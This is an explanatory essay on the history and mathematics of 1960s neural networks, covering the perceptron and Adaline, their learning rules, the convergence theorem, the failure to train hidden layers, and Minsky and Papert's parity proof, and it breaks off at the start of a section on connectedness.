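# Why neural networks stalled between the perceptron and backpropagation, and what the delay did to the field

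## What were the neural networks of the 1960s, and how did they learn?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It can learn to tell a square from a circle from examples paired with the right answers, without anyone programming the steps. A learning rule changes the strength of its connections until its answers match the right ones. The idea grew out of theories of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that either fires or stays silent, and in 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that learning consists of changes in the strength of the connections between neurons. Today's chatbots run on much larger networks of this general kind.

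Two American groups had learning machines by 1960. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, developed the perceptron. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff developed the Adaline. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) reports that both groups published their learning rules in 1960. Both machines could adjust only one layer of connections. Paul Werbos worked out how to train several layers, using the method now called backpropagation, in the early 1970s, but almost nobody noticed. The method spread only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986.

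For about a quarter of a century, the field had machines that learned but no widely known way to train larger ones. Interest in neural networks collapsed between about 1965 and 1971, revived in the 1980s and fell again in the 1990s. How much of this the lack of a known training method explains depends partly on exactly what the early machines could and could not do.

### Units, weights and layers

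A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into an output. A weight is the adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects another. The early networks used threshold units, which give one of two outputs depending on whether the sum passes a threshold θ. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

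o = 1 if s > θ, otherwise o = 0

Some designers used −1 in place of 0. The threshold can be treated as one more weight, w₀ = −θ, on an extra input that always equals 1. The unit then fires whenever the whole sum is above zero, and a learning rule can adjust the threshold just as it adjusts the other weights.

Some people count a network's layers by its rows of units and others by its sets of connections, which often causes confusion. For learning, what matters is the number of layers of *adjustable* weights. A single-layer network has one, even if fixed wiring comes before it, and a multilayer network has two or more. A multilayer network has hidden units between its input and output, and the training examples give no correct answers for these units.

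### The Mark I Perceptron and the Adaline

Rosenblatt used "perceptron" for a family of designs. The first one his team built in hardware was the Mark I, assembled in the second half of 1959. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) credits the Office of Naval Research with supporting the Buffalo programme from July 1957 and the Rome Air Development Center with help on the Mark I.

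The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes how a signal passed through the machine. A modified camera held a 20 by 20 grid of 400 photoresistors where the film would normally go. Each photoresistor that received enough light closed a relay, which sent out 24 volts, positive on one line and negative on another. Randomly laid wires carried these signals to 512 association units. Each unit added up the voltages on its lines and switched on if the total reached a threshold, which was the same for all 512. With the threshold at 2, a unit switched on when its active positive inputs outnumbered its active negative ones by at least two. The association units fed eight response units, and a row of lights showed the output of each as a 1 or a 0.

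The Mark I learned only in the connections between its association units and its response units. When an association unit was on, it sent forward a voltage between −11 and +11 volts, which served as its weight. A potentiometer, a variable resistor with a turning shaft, set the voltage, and a small electric motor turned the shaft. The positions of the 512 shafts were the machine's entire memory. Each association unit had only one weight, and the operator used a plugboard to divide the units among the eight responses. Giving every association unit a separate weight for each response would have required 4,096 weights.

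The machine was slow. At full correcting voltage, a shaft turned at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. To erase what the machine had learned, the operator turned a reset switch, waited about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent, then moved the switch to its next position and waited again.

Training was partly manual too. Hay and colleagues describe an error-correction procedure, which they say generally leads to better learning than forcing the right response each time. The operator showed the camera a pattern, let the machine respond and looked for response units with the wrong value. The operator then flipped a switch for each wrong unit, which sent a correcting voltage back to the motors of the association units that had contributed to the mistake. The operator checked again every few seconds and stopped the correction once the response was right.

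Rosenblatt chose random wiring partly because brain researchers of the 1950s thought the finer connections of the nervous system were largely a matter of chance. He also wanted to show that a machine could learn without an exact wiring diagram. Widrow thought the randomness was a mistake. He later recalled taking an Adaline to Cornell, where Rosenblatt's group struggled to get the perceptron to solve a small problem the Adaline had just solved. He said he tried unsuccessfully to convince Rosenblatt that a random first layer only broke up whatever structure a picture had.

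The Adaline was much smaller, about the size of a small suitcase. Its name stood for "adaptive linear neuron" until neural networks went out of fashion and Widrow's group changed the last word to "element". Its inputs went straight through adjustable weights to a single threshold unit, with no random layer in between. For the weights, Widrow and Hoff invented the memistor, a "resistor with memory" about a centimetre long, whose conductance rose or fell as an electric current plated metal onto it or stripped metal off. The memistor avoided the bulk of motor-driven weights. The Mark I filled a room with 512 of them, and a machine with many thousands would have been impractically large.

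### Two learning rules

The perceptron rule changes each weight after each example by

Δwᵢ = η (t − o) xᵢ

where t is the target (the correct answer), o is the unit's output, xᵢ is the input on that connection and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the steps. Since t and o are each either 0 or 1, the bracket has only three possible values. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the weight on every active input goes up by a fixed amount, and if it fired when it should have stayed silent, those weights go down. Inputs at 0 had no part in the mistake, so their weights stay as they are.

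Widrow and Hoff's rule, called LMS for "least mean square" and sometimes the delta rule, is

Δwᵢ = η (t − s) xᵢ

The only difference is that s, the weighted sum before the threshold, has replaced o. The correction is now proportional to the size of the error, and it continues even when the thresholded output is correct. For example, if the target is 1 and the sum is 0.9, the weights still move a little.

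The LMS rule, unlike the perceptron rule, can be derived by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The squared error on one example, E = (t − s)², has slope −2(t − s)xᵢ with respect to the weight wᵢ. Moving the weight a small distance in the opposite direction, and absorbing the 2 into η, gives exactly the rule above. Widrow and Hoff had the rule for some months before they realised that it was gradient descent. The same derivation fails for the output o, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so there is no slope to follow. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams later developed backpropagation as a generalisation of the LMS rule.

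### Learning OR by hand

For example, the perceptron rule can teach a unit the logical function OR, which is 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). All three weights, including the threshold weight w₀, start at zero, η is 1, and training cycles through the four inputs in that order. The table lists only the steps at which the unit makes a mistake.

| Pass | Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum | Output | Target | New weights (w₀, w₁, w₂) |
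|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) |

In the fourth pass all four answers are right, so the weights never change again. The unit fires when x₁ + x₂ is above zero, which is OR. The corrections partly undo each other. Correcting the mistake in the first pass raised w₀, which caused the first mistake in the second pass.

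On the same task, the LMS rule settles on different weights, those that minimise the squared error over the four examples. These give s = ¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, so the sums are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, each a quarter away from its target. A cut-off at ½ still classifies all four inputs correctly. On harder sets of examples, however, the LMS rule can settle on weights that misclassify an example even when other weights would get everything right, because it reduces the squared error and not the number of mistakes.

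### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt's perceptron convergence theorem was the result that drew people into the field. Under the theorem, if some setting of the adjustable weights classifies every training example correctly, and each example keeps coming back, the error-correction rule will reach a correct setting after a finite number of corrections, regardless of the starting weights or the order of the examples. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, told an interviewer in 1981 that he had not believed this at first and had tremendous admiration for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

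Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof with a geometric interpretation. The argument needs only a few lines. Picture the weights as an arrow w in a space with one dimension per weight. Flip the sign of every input whose target is 0, so that a correct w is one that makes a positive sum with every example z. Each correction then simply adds the misclassified z to w. By assumption there is some arrow w* of length 1 whose sum with every example is at least a positive number γ, the margin. Let R be the length of the longest example. Two things follow, if the weights start at zero:

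- Each correction adds at least γ to the overlap between w and w*, so after k corrections the overlap is at least kγ.
- Each correction adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because the rule only adds z when w and z make a sum of zero or less. After k corrections the length of w is therefore at most R√k.

The overlap cannot exceed the length, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ R²/γ². In the OR example, R² is 3 and the best margin is ⅓, so the rule can make at most 27 corrections, and it made four.

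The theorem is easy to overrate because it applies only when a solution exists. In a perceptron, that solution has to use only the outputs of the association units, since the wiring before them is fixed. If two pictures switched on exactly the same association units, no amount of training could separate them. An operator who doesn't know the margin also can't use the theorem to tell a hard task from an impossible one. And the theorem covers only the training examples, so the builders had to find out mostly by trying how well the machine would do on pictures it had never seen.

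### What one threshold unit cannot do

With two inputs, the equation w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0 describes a straight line, and the unit fires on one side of it. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a higher-dimensional plane. Two classes are linearly separable if such a boundary can divide them. Two binary inputs allow 16 logical functions, and Widrow and Lehr point out that one Adaline can compute 14 of them. With many inputs, only a small fraction of the possible functions is linearly separable.

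This was less of a problem in practice, because a builder seldom needs an arbitrary function of all possible inputs. Two of Widrow's students, Thomas Cover and R. J. Brown, showed in 1964 that a threshold unit can on average learn about twice as many random patterns as it has weights. A unit with a hundred weights could learn to sort about two hundred patterns with randomly assigned answers.

The two functions out of reach are exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and its opposite. To see why, write down what exclusive-or would require of two weights and a threshold:

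- The input (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- The input (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- The input (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- The input (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No learning rule can solve the problem, because no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions.

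The perceptron rule never settles on exclusive-or. If it is run exactly as on OR, starting from zero with η = 1, the weights are (1, −1, 0) after the second pass. In the third pass the unit gets each of the four inputs wrong in turn, and the four corrections bring the weights back to (1, −1, 0), so the rule repeats that pass forever. The LMS rule does settle, more or less, but at best it gives a sum of ½ for every input, halfway between the two answers.

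One hidden unit is enough to solve the problem. The hidden unit h fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The output unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and h with a weight of −2, and it fires when x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5. The sum is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 − 2 = 0 for (1, 1), so the output is right in all four cases.

A perceptron's random wiring might supply such a unit by chance. If one association unit happens to fire only when two particular photocells are both lit, and others each respond to just one of the two, the perceptron rule can learn exclusive-or on those photocells. Some networks, including some perceptrons, could therefore compute exclusive-or. But the builders had no reliable way for a network to create the unit it needed when neither chance nor a designer had provided it, and their attempts to train more than one layer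 had little success.

### The claims of 1958

Rosenblatt's public claims went far beyond sorting patterns with a straight line, and he made them before the Mark I existed. In July 1958 he demonstrated the perceptron to the national press at the US Weather Bureau in Suitland, Maryland, under the sponsorship of the Office of Naval Research. *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book on Rosenblatt's life and work, quotes the coverage at length. The New York Times reported predictions that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and would instantly translate speech in one language into speech or writing in another. It also reported Rosenblatt's opinion that it would be possible in principle to build brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and would be "conscious of their existence". The Boston Globe described an electronic robot that could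 think.

Herbert Nichols of the Christian Science Monitor reported what the audience saw. The system received about 100 squares, each somewhere in the left or right half of a rectangular field, and learned to tell left from right. It picked up the difference after 30 or 40 examples and was correct 97 per cent of the time in 100 trials. Dobson and Mosteirin conclude that this was probably a program simulating a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, an ordinary digital computer. The demonstration was a genuine test of learning, but the task is about as easy as a linearly separable one can be. A single threshold unit solves it if every point on the right has a positive weight and every point on the left has a negative one.

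A few days later, on 13 July, the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* treats the headline as a description of the Mark I, which Rosenblatt's team did not assemble until the following year.

Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had made sweeping claims himself. That summer, in an article for his laboratory's magazine *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that there would soon be a machine capable of "perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control". Dobson and Mosteirin treat the claim that the perceptron needed no human training as a reporter's mistake. Rosenblatt also looked forward to automatic translators, machines that would write abstracts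 for libraries, automatic pilots, and robot passengers that would describe new environments in outer space.

The evidence in the article is much thinner than that. Rosenblatt had a theory of perceptrons that a person trains, and simulations on an IBM 704 agreed with its main predictions. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92 per cent of the time on a figure it had already seen and 85 per cent of the time on a new one. Without a trainer, the same kind of perceptron ended up giving one response to everything. The claim about learning without training rested on a theorem about a modified design, in which the stored values decay with time, and the simulations of that design were still under way.

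He also cautioned that the cost of an association unit would have to fall to a few hundredths of what it then was, and he told readers not to expect practical applications in the immediate future. These cautions came at the end of the article, after the robot passengers, and the newspapers did not print them. Three years later his colleague Albert Murray reported on preliminary experiments in reading aerial photographs with the finished machine. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, described the Mark I's ability more modestly, saying it could learn to recognise "simple graphic forms".

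## Why could the early groups not train more than one layer of weights?

Learning the alphabet took the Mark I close to its limit. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) reported that the machine could learn all 26 letters if each stayed in a fixed position. With two typefaces it never got past about 85 per cent, and on a task this hard, moving a letter was likely to make it respond wrongly. Rosenblatt thought a machine that could also adjust its random wiring might do considerably better. Widrow's group at Stanford University and a group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) also wanted to train a second layer, but neither they nor Rosenblatt found a dependable way to do it.

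### The credit assignment problem

Both learning rules of 1960 require the correct output for each unit they train, but training examples don't give one for hidden units. The most one can ask of a hidden unit is that its activity, in Rosenblatt's words, "aid, rather than hinder" the learning. Working out how much each hidden weight contributed to an output error is called the credit assignment problem, a name that goes back to a 1961 article by Minsky.

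Widrow returned to the problem in the 1980s with Rodney Winter, an air force captain at Stanford. Their paper *MADALINE RULE II* describes two ways to correct a wrong output. The easy way is to adjust the output unit's weights. This fixes the current example but may fail on the whole training set, because the hidden units may have turned the examples into patterns that are not linearly separable. The other way is to change the hidden units so that the output unit receives a different pattern, but this may spoil another output unit's correct answer. Success depends on finding a good set of hidden patterns, which the training examples don't specify.

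Gradient descent offers an answer in principle: change a hidden weight slightly and see what happens to the error. Suppose a hidden unit has the weighted sum u and the output h, and passes h through a weight v to an output unit whose own sum is s. As in the LMS rule, take the error to be E = (t − s)². The slope of E with respect to the hidden weight on input xᵢ is

−2(t − s) × v × h′(u) × xᵢ

where h′(u) is the rate at which the hidden unit's output changes as its sum changes. A threshold unit's output is flat except at the jump, so this rate is zero and so is the whole product. Gradient descent leaves the weight alone however wrong the answer is.

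For example, take a hidden unit with a threshold of 0.5 and a current sum of 0.3. If one of its active inputs is 1 and the weight on it rises by 0.01, the sum becomes 0.31, the unit still does not fire, and the error does not change. If the weight rises by 0.21, the unit fires and s jumps by v. The slope of the error at 0.3 is zero, so it can't be used to detect the jump or to tell whether the jump would help.

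The LMS rule avoids the threshold by measuring the error on the sum before it. That works only for a unit whose sum has a target, and a hidden unit's sum has none. Removing the threshold from the hidden units makes the slope nonzero, but h then equals u, and each path from an input to the output multiplies by w and then by v. A single weight equal to wv would do the same, so the two layers can compute nothing that one layer could not. The second layer needed the threshold to be useful, but the threshold also blocked the signal that could have trained that layer. A sigmoid unit, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, avoids both the zero slope and the collapse into a single layer.

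Widrow and Lehr plotted the error of a single Adaline against its two weights, measuring the error in three ways. The error of the weighted sum forms a smooth bowl with one lowest point. The error after a sigmoid forms a more uneven surface that can have several low points. They judged the error after a hard threshold to be typically much harder to minimise than either. With a finite set of examples, its surface consists of flat terraces with sudden drops between them.

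### Rosenblatt's back-propagating error correction

Rosenblatt called his method the "back-propagating error correction procedure". It resembles the backpropagation of 1986 mainly in name and direction, since it computes no slopes. It sends back guesses about which hidden units were at fault:

1. Compare each output unit with its target. The error is positive if the unit should have been on and negative if it should have been off.
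2. For each hidden unit, look at its connection to every output unit that made an error.
   - If the hidden unit is on and its weight pushes the output the wrong way, mark it to turn off, with probability p₁.
   - If it is off and its weight would have pushed the output the right way, mark it to turn on, with probability p₂.
   - If it is off and its weight is zero or would have pushed the wrong way, mark it to turn on anyway, with a smaller probability p₃.
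3. Add up the marks. Then raise or lower the weights on the hidden unit's active inputs by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the total.

The odd-looking third case gets hidden units to respond when none of them responds to a picture. It also stops a useful unit from dropping out permanently because its weight happened to have the wrong sign for a while.

The rule uses probabilities because Rosenblatt had proved that a deterministic rule could fail. His example has two inputs, two hidden units and two output units. When the first input is on, only the first output should fire, and when the second input is on, only the second output should. All the weights start equal, so the two hidden units always do the same thing, as do the two outputs, and one output is always wrong. Any deterministic rule that uses only the information available at a hidden unit and its connections must correct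 both hidden units identically. They therefore stay identical, although the task requires them to differ. Random corrections make them differ. However, the proof depends on the equal starting weights, and random starting weights would also have made the hidden units differ.

Rosenblatt also proved that his procedure would reach a solution in finite time with probability 1, provided that a solution existed, every picture kept recurring, the weights into the output units stayed within bounds and the three probabilities lay strictly between 0 and 1. The proof relies on the hidden layer changing repeatedly and returning to arrangements that permit a solution. On each return there is some chance that the output weights will reach the solution before the arrangement changes again, so eventually they will. Rosenblatt noted that changing every weight at random would also eventually find a solution,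 if the weights were bounded. His theorem is much weaker than the single-layer convergence theorem because it gives no useful limit on the waiting time, whereas the single-layer theorem limits the number of corrections.

A colleague named Kesler tested the procedure by simulating perceptrons on a Burroughs 220 and an IBM 704, where they had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one experiment the perceptrons had only 20 hidden units for 40 pictures, so few that Rosenblatt expected many of the perceptrons to have no solution unless the first layer could change. With fixed wiring, perceptrons with 50 connections to each hidden unit did worse than those with four. When the first layer could learn, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the 50-connection perceptrons did better than the four-connection ones. They had more connections to choose from and could reduce the useless ones to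 zero. With four connections, learning in the first layer made little difference.

Kesler's runs also showed that if the first layer changed too readily, learning was slower than if it did not change at all, because the hidden units kept changing before the output weights could adjust to them. Rosenblatt therefore made the first layer change slowly. His procedure first tried to correct each mistake by adjusting the output weights, and sent a correction back to the hidden units only if that failed. This made the procedure usable on small problems, but he had no quantitative theory of how it would perform on large ones.

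Rosenblatt had another approach that needed no error signal. In a perceptron with two layers of association units, he let the connections between those layers change according to which pictures followed one another in time. He showed mathematically that if pictures of one class usually follow one another, after enough exposure every picture in the class can come to switch on the same units in the second layer. A single correction at the output would then apply to the whole class. This is a sensible way to learn that a moving object remains the same object. But the connections change without any information about the task, so the layer will merge two pictures that often follow one another even if the trainer wants them kept apart. And if the connections grow too fast compared with their rate of decay, every picture ends up switching on the same units.

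### The Madaline

Widrow's group started from a simpler arrangement, the Madaline, short for "many Adalines". Several Adalines received the same inputs, and a fixed device combined their outputs, for instance by majority vote. The training method, which Widrow and Lehr call Madaline Rule I, changes nothing when the network's answer is right. When the answer is wrong, it adjusts just enough Adalines to reverse the vote, choosing those whose weighted sums are closest to zero.

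A majority vote of three shows how this works. Each output is +1 or −1. The input is (1, 1, −1), where the first 1 is the constant input for the threshold, and the right answer is +1.

| Adaline | Weights (w₀, w₁, w₂) | Sum | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, −0.4, 0.3) | −0.6 | −1 |
| B | (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) | −0.2 | −1 |
| C | (0.3, 0.4, −0.2) | 0.9 | +1 |

The majority vote is −1, which is wrong, and changing one vote would correct it. A and B both voted the wrong way, but B's sum is closer to zero, so the rule trains only B. The LMS rule with a target of +1 and η = ¼ moves each weight by ¼ × (1 + 0.2) = 0.3 in the direction of its input. B's weights become (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), its sum rises to 0.7, and the vote is now two to one for +1. Changing A's vote would have required raising its sum three times as far and would have been more likely to disrupt what A had already learned. Widrow's group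 calls this the principle of minimal disturbance.

The Madaline's training rule solves credit assignment only because the second layer is fixed and simple. The hidden units' votes count equally and a +1 vote can only push the result towards +1, so it is always clear which way to move a hidden unit. A Madaline could compute functions that a single Adaline could not, such as the opposite of exclusive-or, which takes two Adalines feeding an AND gate. The largest Madaline of the early 1960s had 1,000 memistor weights, but it had only one layer of adjustable weights, and a designer had to choose the logic that followed.

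In 1962 William Ridgway, one of Widrow's students, found that even this rule could fail. If the patterns were shown in a fixed repeating order, all the weights could cycle and never settle. According to Winter and Widrow, he showed that the rule would reach a solution, if one existed, when the patterns came in a non-repeating order. Widrow and Lehr make a weaker claim, that the method worked well in simulations but could get stuck when the network could not solve the problem perfectly.

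In a 1962 conference paper, Widrow turned to a network with adjustable weights in both layers. His procedure first looked for the smallest number of first-layer units it could change to make the outputs correct. If no combination worked, it adjusted the output units instead. He hoped that the first layer would learn to respond in the same way to a pattern whatever its position, size or rotation. He wrote that the procedure had worked well in experiments and reported successes with three Adalines in the first layer and one in the second, but he had no proof that it would work in general. Years later he told an interviewer that his group had succeeded only when the second layer was fixed. Both statements could be true if the method worked on four units but never became a general rule.

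Madaline Rule II, a later version that Widrow and Winter developed in 1987, suggests why the early groups could not train more than one layer of weights. It trains two or more layers of threshold units by trial and error. It reverses the output of the hidden unit closest to its threshold and keeps the change only if the number of wrong outputs falls. When single reversals fail, it tries pairs, then threes, and so on. With 20 hidden units there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible threes, so the rule considers only units close to their thresholds.

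Winter and Widrow tested their rule on 16-bit inputs, using a second network with fixed random weights to supply the right answers. A perfect solution therefore existed whenever the two networks had the same design, but the rule rarely learned the training set perfectly. Sometimes it settled in a local minimum, a state that none of its small changes could improve and that it could escape only through a drastic change to the hidden units. The rule directly extended Ridgway's, so multilayer training was possible with threshold units, but it required searching among combinations with no slope to guide the search.

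### Minos

The SRI group, led by Charles Rosen, took up perceptrons after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959 looking for engineers who could build better adjustable weights. With Army money from 1960 they built Minos, which stored 6,600 adjustable weights in magnetic cores, more than any other neural network machine of the period. Its design resembled a Madaline. Its 100 inputs fed 66 threshold units, and fixed majority votes combined groups of these units into outputs. The first version had six outputs, each decided by 11 units.

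Rosen's group chose its features by hand instead of using random wiring. Recent experiments on the vision of cats and frogs had suggested that the first stages of sight pick out local features such as lines and edges, and the group decided to do the same. In the first version, 100 lenses made 100 copies of the image. Each copy passed through a photographic mask that picked out one feature, and a photocell behind each mask gave a yes or a no. The masks detected some of the features that hidden units would otherwise have had to learn, but they could only be as good as the engineers' guesses about which features mattered.

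The published tests are hard to judge. In one, the group trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols, showing five slightly shifted or rotated versions of each of 15 symbols. Minos was still making about five mistakes per pass after 75 passes through the slides, when the projector broke. The group did not test it on symbols it had not seen. The SRI researchers reported that they still needed techniques for overlapping figures in particular. They knew that adjustable weights in the second layer would make the machine more powerful, but they could not find an adequate way to train them. By 1966 the group had turned to a mobile robot.

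### A known gap

Researchers knew about the problem at the time. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins reviewed learning machines in the *Proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers* and used exclusive-or to show what a single layer could not do. He thought adding layers was the most attractive remedy, since a layered network can compute any logical function, but noted that nobody had found general criteria for training the intermediate layers. Nils Nilsson of the SRI group wrote in his 1965 book *Learning Machines* that there were no efficient rules for training every layer of a layered machine. Rosen later said that everybody was aware of the problem. Researchers in Ukraine and Japan did train multilayer networks in the second half of the 1960s, using methods that none of these three groups used.

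Rosenblatt recorded the gap too, in a list of 15 open problems at the end of his book. The fourth was to develop an efficient way to train the connections before the output layer, and the seventh was to determine how long networks with more adaptive layers would take to learn. But he thought the main obstacles were separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations, such as one object being inside another. He saw the earlier problems on the list, including the training of hidden layers, as "mopping-up" operations in areas where some success was already known to be possible. He seems to have underestimated how much depended on the missing training method.

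### Widrow's adaptive filters

Widrow left the field around the middle of the 1960s, mainly, he said, because he could not train layered networks. "We tried to adapt layered neural nets, and never succeeded," he told an interviewer, except with networks whose second layer was fixed. He also had more promising work, because the LMS rule was proving very useful without hidden units or even a threshold.

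An echo canceller on a long-distance telephone line shows why a single layer could be trained. The caller's voice goes out, and a faint copy comes back a moment later. A single linear unit takes the most recent samples of the outgoing voice and predicts the echo as their weighted sum. The circuit subtracts this prediction from the returning signal. The echo that remains is the error, and the LMS rule uses it to adjust the weights until the prediction matches the echo on that line. The returning signal supplies the target directly, so no error has to be divided among hidden units, and the error surface is a bowl with a single lowest point.

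Widrow's group used the same rule in antennas that learned to reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. At Bell Laboratories, Robert Lucky and his colleagues used adaptive filters in modems to correct the distortion of each telephone line. Widrow said this let a line carry four times as much data without becoming less reliable, and he described the adaptive part of a modem as a neural network with one neuron. Although the rule could not train a hidden layer, it became one of the most widely used methods in signal processing, so it is hard to attribute the decision to leave neural networks to poor judgement.

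### Why the threshold unit stayed

Smooth units would have given gradient descent a slope to follow. Widrow and Lehr say that backpropagation never occurred to neural network researchers in the 1960s, largely because they worked almost entirely with hard thresholds. This doesn't explain why they kept the thresholds.

One explanation for the early groups' use of threshold units is McCulloch and Pitts's all-or-none picture of the neuron. This fits Rosenblatt, who wanted models constrained by what was known of the nervous system, but it fits Widrow badly, who said he was doing engineering, not modelling nature, and still used them.

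Hardware is another possible reason. Digital circuits can easily handle a threshold unit's output, and with inputs of +1 and −1 a computer can find the unit's sum by adding and subtracting weights, without multiplying. In the 1980s, Winter and Widrow gave ease of construction on digital chips as a reason for staying with Adalines. But the earlier Mark I and Adaline machines stored their weights as continuous quantities and added them up as analogue signals, so passing on a smooth output would probably not have been much harder. Calculating slopes might have been. Widrow and Lehr report that backpropagation later ran into trouble on analogue hardware because real circuits do not reproduce the smooth curve and its slope accurately. This could explain why an attempt in 1962 might have failed, but not why nobody in these groups made one.

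The habit of treating learning as the construction of logic functions probably mattered more, because engineers and brain modellers shared it. Hawkins discussed networks as logical circuits, and Nilsson called the units threshold logic units. Widrow's group measured the Adaline by how many logical functions it could compute, and used AND, OR and majority gates as the final stage of its Madalines. Someone building a logic circuit would treat a gate that is 70 per cent on as faulty, so training becomes a search through separate possible sets of gates for the right one.

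Rosenblatt had considered smooth units, although Widrow later said that nobody at the time knew anything about them. One of the last schemes in Rosenblatt's book changes all the weights slightly at random when the network does badly. The changes fade unless the overall error falls, in which case they become permanent. Rosenblatt pointed out that this would work best if the output units were continuous, because any small random change would then have an even chance of being an improvement. So he had a single measure of the total error, small changes to the weights and smooth outputs, but he searched at random for changes that reduced the error. The simulations were still running when the book went to press.

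## What did Minsky and Papert's book prove, and did it end the research?

In 1961 Marvin Minsky wrote, without proof, that perceptrons with random wiring could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts". He and Rosenblatt had attended the same New York high school, and people who went to the conferences of the period remembered their public arguments as entertaining. In 1963 the mathematician Seymour Papert joined Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the two set out to determine exactly what perceptrons could and could not compute. Confirming or rejecting a single intuition sometimes took them years. They published the results in *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969). Nearly all of the book concerns networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and about a page gives their opinion of networks with more.

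### Fixed detectors and one adjustable layer

The perceptron in the book takes in a grid of points, each black or white, and answers a yes-or-no question about the figure X that the black points form. A set of detectors, which the authors call partial predicates, each give a 1 or a 0 that depends on some of the points. A threshold unit then takes a weighted vote, and the answer is yes if

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₘφₘ(X) > θ

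where φ₁(X) is the output of the first detector and α₁ is its weight. Training can change the weights and the threshold θ, but not the detectors. Rosenblatt's association units are detectors in this sense. The book's machine is more generous than the Mark I in one respect, because a detector may compute any yes-or-no function of its points, however complicated, whereas an association unit could only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

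Minsky and Papert limited how much of the image each detector could cover, because otherwise one detector could compute the right answer by itself and there would be nothing to prove. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its detectors depends on. In a diameter-limited perceptron, the points of each detector must also lie within a circle of a fixed size. Each association unit of the Mark I was connected to at most 40 of the 400 photoresistors, scattered at random, so the machine had an order of at most 40 and no limit on diameter.

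A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, but adding one detector that covers both points makes it computable, so exclusive-or has order 2. The book is about how the order of a task changes as the number of points grows, although people often summarise it as a proof that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or.

For some tasks the order does not change with the size of the grid. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, and this property of the whole shape can be checked three points at a time. A figure fails to be convex exactly when there are three points in a line such that the outer two are in the figure and the middle one is not. A perceptron can have one detector for every such triple, each with a weight of −1, and a threshold of −1, so that a single violation makes it answer no. Convexity therefore has order 3 on a grid of any size.

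### Parity

The parity question is whether the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can answer it for every figure only if at least one detector covers the entire grid. The proof supposes that some perceptron of order k gets parity right on n points, and then shows that k cannot be smaller than n:

1. Replace every detector with masks. A mask is a detector that gives 1 when all the points in a certain set are black. Any detector equals a weighted sum of masks on its own points. For example, "a is black and b is white" is the mask for a minus the mask for a and b together. The new perceptron computes the same thing, and no mask covers more than k points.
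2. Average over all rearrangements of the points. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so shuffling the points and keeping the weights gives another perceptron that is always right. The average of all these perceptrons is right too, because an average of numbers above θ is above θ. In the averaged perceptron, all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. Count the masks that switch on. A figure with m black points switches on m masks of size one, m(m − 1)/2 masks of size two, and so on. The count for size j is a polynomial in m of degree j, so the whole weighted sum is a polynomial P(m) of degree at most k.
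4. Compare the sum with the threshold. P(0) must not exceed θ, P(1) must exceed it, P(2) must not, and so on up to P(n). If any of these sums equals θ exactly, raise θ slightly. The curve then crosses the level θ n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k is at least n.

To compute parity on the Mark I's grid, one association unit would have needed connections to all 400 photoresistors, ten times its limit. A unit connected to every point and able to compute any function of them could compute parity by itself.

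### Connectedness

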